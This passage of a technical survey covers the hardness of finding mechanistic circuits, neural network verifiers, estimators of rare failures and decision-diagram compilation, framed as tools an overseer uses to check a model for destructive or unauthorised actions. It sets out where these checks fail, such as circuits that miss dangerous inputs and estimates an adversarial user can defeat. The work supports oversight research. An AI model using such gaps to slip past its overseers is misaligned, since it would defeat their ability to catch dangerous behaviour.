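The proof for sufficient mechanistic circuits turns a known hard problem into a network. Suppose we want to find three people in a crowd who all know one another. We build a network with an input neuron, a neuron for each person, a neuron for each pair who know each other, and an output neuron. A pair's neuron is active only if both people's neurons are present, and the output neuron is active only if at least three pair neurons are active.

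Now we ask for a mechanistic circuit of at most eight neurons that still produces the output. The input neuron, the output neuron and three neurons for pairs take up five places, which leaves room for three people. If three people form three pairs who know each other, all three know one another. The same construction works for groups of any size k, so a fast search for mechanistic circuits would also quickly solve the NP-complete problem of finding such groups.

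The global version adds a "for all" to the "there is", since the chosen neurons must match the model on every input. The proof starts with a list of cases that together cover every input, and the problem is to decide whether k of them are enough to cover every input. Each case becomes a pair of neurons, so choosing neurons means choosing cases, and even checking one choice means checking every input.

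This gap between local and global affects which tools researchers can use. They can translate the NP-complete problems into satisfiability problems and use existing solvers, which often work well despite the problems' worst-case difficulty. No such efficient translation exists for the global sufficiency problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

### Small networks and approximate answers

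Finding a mechanistic circuit remains hard even in shallow networks, because the network in the proof always has four layers. It also remains hard when the search is limited to small circuits. Testing every set of ten neurons in a network of a million would take about 3 × 10⁵³ runs. The number of runs is polynomial in the size of the network, but the exponent grows with the number of neurons in the set. Adolfi and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid such growth in general unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal.

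Like the conjecture that P and NP differ, the conjecture that these two classes differ is unproven but widely believed.

An overseer might accept a mechanistic circuit that is slightly too large, or a search that occasionally fails. Adolfi and colleagues considered five such compromises:

- a result that exceeds the smallest possible size by at most a fixed number of neurons
- a result as close as desired to the smallest size, in percentage terms, in exchange for more computing time
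- a fast algorithm that is wrong on only a small number of problems
- a fast randomised algorithm that is right with high probability
- an algorithm that is always right and fast with high probability

Under standard conjectures, none of them is possible in general for the smallest sufficient mechanistic circuit, or for the smallest sets in the ablation, clamping and patching queries. Counting the sufficient circuits is also hard, so researchers can't easily tell whether a network contains enough of them that a simple search is likely to find one.

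### Settling for one breaking point

The local quasi-minimal problems in the table are easier. A quasi-minimal mechanistic circuit reproduces the output and comes with one neuron whose removal is known to break it. Adolfi and colleagues find one with a form of binary search:

1. Put the neurons in any order, preferably with those that seem least important first.
2. Note that the full network works and that an empty one doesn't.
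3. Remove the neurons up to a point halfway between a version that works and one that fails, and run what is left.
4. Repeat between the new result and the nearest version with the opposite result, until the two versions differ by a single neuron.

The mechanistic circuit is the last version that works, and the breaking point is the neuron that separates it from the failing version. Finding them takes about ten runs for a network of 1,000 neurons and about twenty for a network of one million. The number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the number of neurons, but the algorithm only has to find one place along a single sequence where success turns into failure, and at least one such place always exists.

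The overseer gives up any assurance about the other neurons. If the first neuron in the order is essential, every later version fails and the algorithm returns the entire network, which correctly solves the quasi-minimal problem but explains little. The breaking point also shows only that removing that neuron breaks the mechanistic circuit in isolation. In the full network, other neurons may compensate for its removal.

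Greedy pruning keeps going after the first failure, so it often gives a smaller circuit, but it can still stop too early. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the output and another subtracts 1. Removing either neuron changes the output, but removing both does not, so a procedure that tests one neuron at a time keeps both. It is an open problem whether a fast algorithm can find a truly minimal mechanistic circuit of any size, even for one input.

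Adolfi and colleagues suggest that greedy pruning gives interesting results because it is well suited to quasi-minimal problems. This would also explain some common complaints, such as that the circuits it finds contain superfluous parts and fail on inputs outside the test set. This is plausible, though these failures could have simpler causes, such as a badly chosen test set.

### Does the worst case matter for trained models?

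These proofs use untrained networks built to encode hard problems. A language model might have structure that makes its mechanistic circuits easier to find. It also has attention layers, which multilayer perceptrons lack.

Adolfi and colleagues reply that too little is known about trained networks to justify more optimistic assumptions, and that the mixed results of existing search methods agree with their theory. They add that their results are relevant to any search among a transformer's neurons, because transformers contain multilayer perceptrons. They accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, such as many redundant mechanistic circuits for the same behaviour, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Redundancy would create a different problem, because each circuit would be a competing explanation of the behaviour.

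The point about transformers holds for any method meant to work on all of them. The failures of existing methods are weaker evidence of difficulty, because a method can fail on an easy problem. The theory rules out a fast method that always succeeds, but it doesn't show how often a good method succeeds on the models people use.

Several methods from 2026 make the search much faster. Yin and colleagues' CircuitLasso records the activity of a model's components on many inputs, then uses linear regression to predict each component's activity from that of earlier ones. A penalty sets most coefficients to zero, and the remaining ones become the circuit's connections. On 17 tasks with known mechanistic circuits, its circuits differed from the known ones by an average of 3.16 connections, compared with 2.98 for a leading gradient-based method, but it took 16.3 seconds per task instead of 49.1. On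 Gemma-2-9B, a language model with about 9 billion parameters, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to select features relevant to a classification task, while a method based on interventions took 908.

CircuitLasso is this fast because it doesn't intervene on the model, so a connection it finds may reflect only a correlation. In GPT-2 small, it connected a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues consider this connection spurious and think the two concepts probably often occurred in the same sentences. They warn against reading CircuitLasso's coefficients as exact causal effects and don't guarantee faithfulness.

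*MechRL* (2026) is closer to knowledge compilation because it does much of the work in advance. It trains an agent to remove connections from a model's graph and rewards it when the remaining part stays faithful under interventions. After training on twelve behaviours, the agent could find mechanistic circuits for new behaviours without a fresh search. Researchers can also skip training a sparse autoencoder if ordinary neurons serve just as well, as Arora and colleagues found. Searches have also grown in scale. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a pipeline that discovered thousands of mechanistic circuits without anyone specifying the behaviours first.

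These findings are consistent with the hardness results, because the methods do not guarantee the smallest mechanistic circuit or agreement on every input. They suggest that the computation needed to search is no longer the main obstacle for an overseer who can accept a result without these guarantees.

### Questioning what the search found

A mechanistic circuit is a neural network, usually a smaller one than the original. Changing the value of one neuron on one input and observing the result takes a single forward pass. Questions about all inputs are as hard in general for circuits as for any network, because the whole network counts as a sufficient mechanistic circuit of itself. A fast algorithm for answering such questions about every circuit would therefore also work on every network.

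| Question about a mechanistic circuit with yes-or-no inputs | Cost |
|---|---|
| What would it output on this input if this neuron had another value? | One forward pass |
| Can removing at most k neurons change its output on this input? | NP-complete |
| Does it ever produce this output? | NP-complete |
| Does it always produce this output? | coNP-complete |
| On how many inputs does it produce this output? | #P-complete |

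These questions are easier for a DNNF or d-DNNF because of properties that mechanistic circuits usually lack. A decomposable "and" never joins parts that share variables, while neurons in the same layer typically share inputs. Suppose we add to the small model a neuron g that is active only for harmless actions, and another neuron that is active only when both g and h are. Each of g and h can be active, so an algorithm that checks them separately would report that the new neuron can be active too. But h is active only when D is true and g only when D is false, so no input activates both.

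An attribution graph's error terms and attention patterns are specific to one prompt, so an overseer can't use the graph to answer questions about other prompts, no matter how much computing time is available. Ameisen and colleagues also examined connection strengths that stay the same across prompts, but many of the strongest connections are between features that are never active together in practice.

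Restricting the questions to a small domain helped. Adding two numbers from 0 to 99 gives only 10,000 prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues could record how each feature responds to all of them. On a domain this small, an overseer can answer consistency and worst-case queries by running the model on every prompt. This soon becomes impossible as prompts get longer, since ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10⁵⁰ prompts.

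### What the search has bought

The most measurable advantage of a mechanistic circuit is its smaller size. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 8.25 trillion sets of five neurons that an overseer could try removing to reverse a decision. A circuit of 50 neurons has about 2.1 million, which a computer can test one by one. Some questions about all inputs also become manageable. If the circuit has 20 yes-or-no inputs, about a million runs cover every case. If the inputs can take any value in a range and the neurons are all ReLUs, a program can instead go through the possible combinations of active and inactive neurons, of which there are at most 1,048,576 for 20 neurons. Each combination gives a set of linear conditions that the program can check in polynomial time.

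Similarly, Adolfi and colleagues showed that the difficulty of a robustness query for a single input depends mainly on how many neurons the overseer wants to test, even if the rest of the network is large. Testing every subset of a group of 20 neurons takes about a million runs.

Naming the parts of a circuit is also useful, although its value is harder to measure. An overseer who knows which features represent Texas can ask what happens when California features replace them. That intervention would take one forward pass even without a mechanistic circuit, but the search for the circuit gives the overseer a reason to try it before millions of others.

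The small model has fewer neurons and is easier to question, but this helps little if the search removed a part that matters to the question. If an overseer asks whether the small model without h ever executes a destructive, unconfirmed action in a monitored session, they will quickly get the answer "yes", even though the full model never does this.

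## Can a circuit carry a guarantee over all inputs?

The small model without h matches the full model on 15 of 16 inputs and fails on the dangerous one. An overseer could rule out such a failure with a proof that a mechanistic circuit stays close to the model on every input in a stated set. Programs called neural network verifiers can produce such proofs for small networks. Two weaker alternatives are to prove that the model is right on at least a certain share of inputs, or to estimate how often it fails. None of these methods requires compiling the model.

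### How a verifier reasons

A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property of the outputs. It either proves that the property holds for every input in the set, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. The inputs are usually real numbers, so the set is infinite and the verifier can't test them one by one.

It calculates bounds instead. To check whether the small model refuses every unauthorised action, we can let its inputs take any value from 0 to 1. When A is 0, the second neuron computes max(0, 0 − h). Since h is never negative, the output is always 0. This short argument covers the whole region, including the eight yes-or-no inputs.

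Bounds can also be too loose to prove a true property. The previous section added a neuron g that is active only for harmless actions, and another that is active only when both g and h are. Write these as g = max(0, 1 − D) and k = max(0, g + h − 1). In fact k is always 0, but a verifier may need several attempts to prove it:

1. It bounds each neuron separately. Both g and h can reach 1, so k could be as high as 1.
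2. It writes each bound as a linear function of the inputs. Here h is at most (D − C + M + 1)/3. Raising D raises this bound but lowers g, so the two effects partly cancel, and k is at most 2/3.
3. It splits the problem into two cases. If h is inactive, g + h − 1 equals −D. If h is active, g + h − 1 equals M − C − 1. Neither can be above 0, so k is always 0.

The leading verifiers combine linear bounds with splitting. They need to split only on neurons that are active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. With n such neurons there may be 2ⁿ cases, but good bounds often settle groups of cases at once.

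### Comparing a circuit with its model

A verifier normally checks one network, but a claim about a circuit involves both the circuit and the model. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) solve this by joining the model and a copy of the circuit into one network. Both halves receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs.

They call a circuit input-robust if this difference stays within a tolerance δ for every input in a region. The region usually contains every input within a small distance ε of a few examples. Components outside the circuit keep a constant value, such as zero.

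Suppose the circuit is the small model without h. For an authorised, destructive, confirmed action in a monitored session, the circuit and the full model both output 1. If C falls to 0.9, h rises to 0.1, so the full model outputs 0.9 while the circuit still outputs 1. Within a distance of 0.1 from the original input, the circuit is therefore input-robust for a tolerance of 0.1 but not for 0.05.

Holding the outside components at zero can hide their influence. On an authorised, harmless, confirmed action, h is already zero, so the circuit matches the model exactly there and at all nearby inputs. But if h had its value from a dangerous action, the output would drop from 1 to 0. A second guarantee, patching robustness, covers this case. It requires the circuit's output on the example inputs to stay within δ of the model's for all values the outside components can take on inputs in the region.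 To check this, the verifier gives the two halves different inputs and copies the outside values from the model into the circuit.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

The whole model trivially passes both tests, so a useful guarantee also needs a small circuit. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" with a toy network that has two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

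- v₁ computes x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both compute x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ both compute "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true".
- v₆ is always false.

The network outputs true when an odd number of components are true. The two equal pairs cancel, so the output is always x₂.

| Kind of minimality | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
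| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer components works | v₁ |

The locally minimal example still has two superfluous components, v₂ and v₃. Greedy pruning can get stuck here, as it can with the two neurons in the previous section whose effects cancel.

Greedy pruning can get stuck because adding a component can break a working circuit. For example, v₁ may work alone but fail together with v₂. A test is monotonic if a circuit that passes still passes when components are added. With a monotonic test, a single pass of greedy pruning always ends in a subset-minimal circuit. The pass keeps a component only if the circuit at that point fails without it. The final circuit is a subset of that circuit, so by monotonicity no part of the final circuit can pass without that component.

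Without monotonicity, the pruning has to repeat its passes until no more components can be removed. For a network with 72 components, this may take thousands of tests instead of 72, and it guarantees only local minimality.

Hadad and colleagues prove that testing input and patching robustness together is monotonic under two conditions. First, the patching region must contain the input region. Second, if one input produces certain values in some components, and another input produces certain values in other components, a single input must produce both sets of values.

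The second condition fails for g and h, for example, because no input activates both. Components that share inputs can easily break it, just as they break decomposability. An overseer could make the test monotonic by also allowing combinations of values that no input can produce, but then fewer small circuits would pass.

Monotonicity also helps find the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the model breaks the match. Every working circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set, and the smallest collection that does so is a smallest working circuit. A partial list of blocking sets still gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. In tests on a network that classifies handwritten digits, some circuits found by greedy pruning met this bound exactly.

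### What the certificates cost

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on four small image networks. They ran greedy pruning twice for each batch of images, once checking the circuit only on those images and once using the verifier α,β-CROWN to check it over the whole region around them. They then used the verifier to test whether the circuits checked only on the images also held over that region.

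| Dataset | Components in the network | Average size, sampled | Sampled circuits that held | Time, sampled | Average size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
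| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits held, and they were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. But certifying a CIFAR-10 circuit took almost 50 minutes, about 13,000 times as long as sampling. The networks are also tiny, and the one for MNIST has 10,479 parameters.

Each sampled circuit had to match the model on only three images, and testing more points in the surrounding region might have caught some of the failures. The main test for MNIST was also strict, comparing the circuit's score for the correct digit with the model's. A looser test required only that the correct digit keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, and 73.0% of sampled circuits passed. Under this test, the certified circuits had 12.0 neurons, against 5.2 for the sampled ones.

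A larger region can also remove the advantage of a small circuit. When the distance ε for MNIST rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.75 of the network's 31 neurons. None of the sampled circuits held at ε = 0.05.

The results for patching robustness were similar. Circuits found by setting components outside the circuit to zero or their average values were robust in 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the dataset. The certified circuits for CIFAR-10 were always robust but kept 65.6 of the 72 filters on average.

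To certify a circuit, the verifier has to analyze the whole model once for every component it tries to remove. An overseer with only one worst-case question about the region would do better to run the verifier on that question directly. Like compilation, certifying a circuit first is worthwhile only if the overseer has many questions to answer.

### Do solvers make the hardness irrelevant?

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard, but solvers can often solve instances of NP-hard problems quickly. If they usually succeed on the networks people care about, the complexity results in the earlier sections may matter little in practice.

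The best evidence comes from an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN won again and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Some of the results support the objection strongly:

- One benchmark uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. When researchers first verified them, the times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes each.
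- Another turns 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks, so its problems belong to a family that is NP-complete by design. Four tools solved all 100.
- The largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties.

Verifiers may also improve quickly now that AI can write them. The runner-up, Vibecheck, took two months to build with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It solved 3,108 problems and gave no incorrect answers.

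But each property of VGG-16 concerns small changes to one image, and some allow changes to only a single pixel. A proof of such a property does not cover other images. The competition also includes a benchmark of properties that must hold for every state of a system. Three tools solved all 12 of its problems, but the networks have only two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters.

Verification can also get harder quickly as networks grow. One contributor trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make their robustness provable, then gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds to check each of 60,000 properties. It timed out on 5% of the properties overall, and on 14% of those for the wider of two networks trained to resist the same small changes. The wider network was slightly more accurate on ordinary images (85.4% against 83.5%), but the verifier could certify fewer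 of its answers (60.3% against 66.0%).

How a network is written also affects how hard it is to verify. A program called ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing its behaviour. It turns neurons that were always active or always inactive in the region into ones that need a case split. Two verification tools still solved every problem in the ReluSplitter benchmark, but another solved only 27.5%. Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore take a solver different amounts of time, just as two formulas for the same function can take different amounts of time to query.

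Verifiers can also give wrong answers, because they do arithmetic with limited precision and some have bugs. The organisers counted one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from another leading tool, NeuralSAT. Ladner and colleagues set a longer-term goal for tools to output a proof whenever they report that no counterexample exists, which would let a separate program check the answer.

The objection therefore holds for many small networks and small regions. An overseer can't tell from NP-hardness whether a particular query will finish, and running a verifier is often the quickest way to find out.

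### How far language models are from this

None of the competition's benchmarks verifies a language model. The closest one checks a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that takes each sentence as a list of 30 numbers. A separate language model produces these numbers, and the verifier doesn't check that model. Each problem concerns a box containing the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence. The box may include points that no sentence produces, and other rewordings may fall outside it.

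The competition's image transformers give some idea of how hard language models would be to verify. These transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. With 100 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters, so parameter count alone doesn't explain the difficulty. Attention multiplies activations together and passes them through a softmax, and linear functions bound these operations less tightly than they bound a ReLU.

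Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 properties. But the benchmark's designers had removed the cases where an attack could find a counterexample, so the benchmark is poor at exposing false proofs. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

The input set for an image is usually a small neighbourhood in which all the inputs look alike, but an overseer of a language model may also want to ask about all prompts up to some length, which can differ in every word.

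Some researchers have proved narrower properties. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) presents an algorithm that can prove that a given text "overwhelms" a transformer, meaning that no further text up to a stated length can change its output. The algorithm's running time grows roughly with the cube of that length, although the number of possible further texts grows exponentially. This is a guarantee over all inputs of a certain form, but the property is unusually convenient to prove because the model is ignoring part of its input, and the tests used a single-layer transformer.

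*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) takes an observation about attention on one input and certifies it for a bounded region around that input. For example, it can address whether the same few positions keep receiving the most attention. This provides guarantees for the kind of claim made in a circuit explanation, but again only for inputs near the original one.

Other work aims to verify larger models. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a deterministic verifier for language models, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies two techniques for dividing large models among many processors. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) is more theoretical. It matches types of transformer with simpler abstract machines whose abilities mathematicians already understand.

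### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In Hadad and colleagues' work, the verifier checks the explanation. An explanation can also shorten a proof about the model. Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that pick the largest number in a list.

The simplest way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on every list. With 100 possible numbers and lists of four, that takes 100 million runs. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model.

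Suppose researchers find that the model attends to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can check these two steps separately. In outline, it uses 10,000 values for how strongly each number attracts attention from each other number, and another 10,000 for how strongly attending to each number promotes each possible answer. It then calculates from these values which lists the model must get right.

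The shorter proof has to allow for whatever the explanation leaves out. For example, some attention still goes to the smaller numbers, and a proof that doesn't track the effect of this attention on each list must assume that it always favours the wrong answer. If the correct answer wins even then, the proof counts the list as correct. Otherwise it counts the list as a possible error, although the model may get it right. The resulting lower bound on accuracy may be well below the true figure.

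There is therefore a trade-off between the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed bound on performance. A good explanation improves the trade-off by showing which details the proof can safely skip. Gross and colleagues also found that they could use the tightness of the bound to grade how faithful an explanation is. A wrong explanation can weaken the bound, but the bound still holds because the proof checks every step against the weights.

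The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Trained weights contain many small irregularities that fit no pattern. In practice these mostly cancel, but a proof that doesn't calculate them one by one must allow for all of them adding up in the worst direction. That allowance grows with each step of the computation. Even for their one-layer, attention-only transformers, they could not shorten the part of the proof about copying very much.

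Later work proved useful bounds for transformers that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, and for more general group operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that more detailed explanations again gave better bounds. But researchers wrote all these proofs by hand, which the paper identifies as the main barrier to applying the method to larger models. It proposes building proofs from a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but learns one set of features for several parts of a model. How to turn this into a complete formal proof is still an open question.

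Even a tight bound of this kind doesn't settle the overseer's worst-case query. If a proof shows that a model is right on at least 99% of inputs, the model may still be wrong on up to 1%, and the bound doesn't identify those inputs. If the model can execute destructive actions, the overseer may care most about the inputs it gets wrong.

### Estimating how often a failure occurs

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has taken this approach to rare failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) define the task as estimating the probability that a language model outputs a target token when its inputs are drawn from a given distribution.

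Adversarial training is the usual way to improve a model's worst behaviour. Developers search for an input that makes the model misbehave, then train on it. This doesn't help if the search finds nothing. Estimating the probability of misbehaviour is meant to address this weakness, because the estimate could still show that bad inputs exist.

Simple sampling has the same weakness. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a sample of a million will contain no failures 99.9% of the time, giving an estimated failure rate of zero. Yet a model that receives a billion such inputs a day would fail about once a day.

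Wu and Hilton compared two better approaches. Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the target more likely, then corrects for the change. A triggering input that is 500 times as likely under the altered distribution counts as 1/500 of a case. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its activations, and calculates how much of that distribution would lead to the target, so it doesn't need to find a triggering input.

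Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation. On one small transformer, Wu and Hilton report average errors of 2.2 and 3.3 for two versions of importance sampling, 3.8 and 5.8 for two versions of activation extrapolation, and 6.5 for a constant guess. These averages cover eight kinds of input, including English, Spanish and computer code.

Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both have trouble estimating the probability of the rarest outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds that importance sampling often samples no input that triggers the output, so its estimate falls to zero. A leading version of activation extrapolation tends to overestimate instead, because it treats uncorrelated parts of the activations as independent, which they may not be.

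The paper's own method divides the rare event into stages. Given a score for how close each input comes to triggering the failure, the method first estimates what fraction of inputs reach a low score, then what fraction of those reach a higher one, and so on. If one in ten of the inputs that reach each of nine stages passes it, the failure has a probability of one in a billion, but no stage requires finding anything rarer than one in ten.

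Such an estimate is useful only if the inputs come from the assumed distribution. A user who is trying to make the model misbehave doesn't choose prompts at random and may quickly find the one prompt in a billion that works. The worst-case query, unlike the estimate, covers that user. The estimate is also not a proof, so even a very small value can't show that the true probability is zero.

ARC has since moved to the more basic question of when understanding a network's structure can beat sampling. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling the whole event would take about 10¹⁸ trials. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability from about three million samples and multiply the results. The same rule lets an algorithm multiply counts at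 a decomposable "and", and it fails in the same way if the conditions share causes.

ARC conjectures that something similar is possible much more generally. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton says that any quantity random sampling can estimate should have a "mechanistic" algorithm that uses the network's structure and does at least as well. So far the evidence comes mainly from networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that uses no samples and is substantially more efficient than sampling for wide, untrained multilayer perceptrons. ARC has launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for such networks.

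A trained network has structure that random weights lack, and an estimator would have to account for it. ARC hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator would have to stay accurate during that training, which could also lower the estimate by making the model fail in ways the estimator misses.

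## What can decision diagrams answer, and how large do they become?

A verifier settles one question about one region, and the estimators in the previous section can miss failures. A decision diagram of the whole model would answer many questions exactly, including how many inputs lead to a failure and which ones. The small model's diagram has only four decision nodes. For a trained network, someone has to build the diagram, and it may be too large to store.

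### Compiling one neuron

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) compiles networks with yes-or-no inputs and step activations. A neuron with a step activation outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so it computes a Boolean function even if its weights are real numbers. For example, suppose a neuron outputs 1 when 1.15x + 0.95y − 1.05z is at least 0.52. If z is 0, it outputs 1 when at least one of x and y is 1, but if z is 1, both x and y must be 1.

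To build a diagram for a neuron, a compiler tests the inputs one at a time and tracks how much the remaining inputs must contribute. Two paths that leave the same amount lead to the same remaining function, so they can share a node. For example, if a neuron outputs 1 when at least 50 of its 100 inputs are true, the paths "true, false" and "false, true" both require at least 49 of the remaining 98 inputs to be true, so they can share a node. The whole diagram has 50 × 51 = 2,550 decision nodes, although the neuron has 2¹⁰⁰ possible input combinations.

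For whole-number weights, the same method gives a diagram of size at most proportional to n × W, where n is the number of inputs and W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. The running time is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that it is polynomial in the values of the weights but not in their number of digits, since each extra digit can make W ten times larger. With real-valued weights, two paths rarely leave exactly the same amount, and the general bound that Shi and colleagues cite grows as 2 to the power n/2.

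Rounding the weights avoids this. Shi and colleagues trained single neurons with 256 inputs to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1. Two digits of precision kept accuracy at 98.6%, and one digit gave about 97.8%. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. A diagram built from rounded weights represents the rounded neuron exactly, but that neuron may classify some inputs differently from the original.

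### From neurons to a network

Connecting the neurons' diagrams as the neurons are connected gives a Boolean circuit for the whole network. This circuit is usually hard to query because neurons in the same layer share inputs, so the circuit is not decomposable. Shi and colleagues compiled it into a sentential decision diagram (SDD) by combining the SDDs that feed into each gate, from the inputs to the output. Each combination takes polynomial time, but a network needs many of them, and the sizes of the SDDs can multiply each time.

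Shi and colleagues tried this on networks that distinguish two handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. A 3 × 3 filter reduces the image to a 7 × 7 grid, a 2 × 2 filter reduces that to a 3 × 3 grid, and one output neuron takes the nine results as input, for a total of 59 neurons. They trained the networks with smooth activations, then replaced these with step functions and compiled the resulting networks without rounding, so the SDDs match the step-function versions exactly.

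Two networks for telling the digit 1 from the digit 2 differed only in their random starting points. Here the robustness of an image is the smallest number of pixel flips that changes its label.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the SDD | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
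| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |

Shi and colleagues give no compile times, but the diagrams are tiny compared with the 2²⁵⁶ possible images. The two networks have similar accuracy but very different robustness. The figures for all possible images need some caution, because nearly all of those images look like random noise. On real digits, the first network is still more robust, but by a much smaller margin.

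The calculation starts with every image that the network labels "1". Each round keeps only the images that stay in the current set after any single flip. An image that drops out in the third round has a robustness of 3, and counting the images left after each round gives the average. A satisfiability solver can find the robustness of one image without compilation, and Shi and colleagues expect such solvers to scale better. The compiled form is most useful for the average over all images, which requires counting.

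A third network, which distinguished 0 from 1 with 98.74% accuracy, had an SDD with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. For one image of a 0, three white pixels were a sufficient reason for the classification, meaning that the network outputs 0 whatever the values of the other 253 pixels. Shi and colleagues filled in those other pixels to make the image look like a 1, and the network classified it as a 0. The SDD also showed that a block of pixels near the middle had no effect on the output.

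### Larger networks and smaller regions

Compilers have since handled larger networks, mostly by covering fewer inputs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, compiled binarized neural networks into OBDDs. Weights of 1 and −1 turn each neuron into a condition of the form "at least k of these n inputs have the right value", which has a small diagram, as in the example with 100 inputs. Their networks classify handwritten digits into ten classes. When the diagrams had to cover every possible input, they grew quickly:

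| Inputs | Hidden neurons in each layer | Nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 288 | almost none |
| 16 | 32 | 18,864 | 0.78 s |
| 16 | 64, 32 | 17,636 | 28 s |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 152,830,875 | 3 hours |
| 64 | 10 | none | stopped after 8 hours |

The network with 36 inputs got only 27% of digits right, so this is a large diagram for a very poor classifier.

Much larger networks could be compiled when the diagram covered only images close to a given one. Zhang and colleagues compiled a network with 784 inputs, 180 hidden neurons and 88% accuracy over all images that differ from a test image in at most six pixels. This took four minutes on average and produced about 2.9 million nodes. The region contains about 320 trillion of the roughly 10²³⁶ possible images. A network with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, the largest neural network compiled exactly in any of the work described here,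 took about three hours per image and ran out of time on one of the ten images.

Within such a region, the diagrams give exact counts of the inputs that the model gets wrong. One network with 100 inputs mislabelled an average of 45% of the images that differed from a test image by at most two pixels. Zhang and colleagues' tool was between 5 and 1,340 times as fast as an approximate counter. That counter was supposed to stay within its error bound at least 80% of the time, but did so in 89 of 115 cases (77%).

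According to *QVIP* (2022), decision-diagram methods can hardly be extended from networks with one-bit weights to networks whose weights have several bits, because the number of possible values becomes too large.

Compilers now also handle other kinds of model. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) compiles classifiers that calculate the probability of each class from a network of dependencies. It produces one circuit per class, in which the parts of every "or" share no variables, whereas decomposability requires this of every "and".

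But exact compilation still fails on some problems that look small. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) reports that no compiler its authors know of can produce a circuit of polynomial size for a 9 × 9 Sudoku in reasonable time. A Sudoku has only 729 yes-or-no variables, one for each digit in each cell. The paper looks for good approximations instead.

Language models are far outside this range, and researchers have extracted automata and programs from them rather than compiling them whole.

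### The order of the variables

The size of a diagram also depends on the order in which it tests the variables. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm if an agent requests any tool that its operator has barred. For each tool i, let xᵢ be true if the agent requests it and yᵢ be true if the operator has barred it. With n tools, the alarm function is

(x₁ and y₁) or (x₂ and y₂) or … or (xₙ and yₙ).

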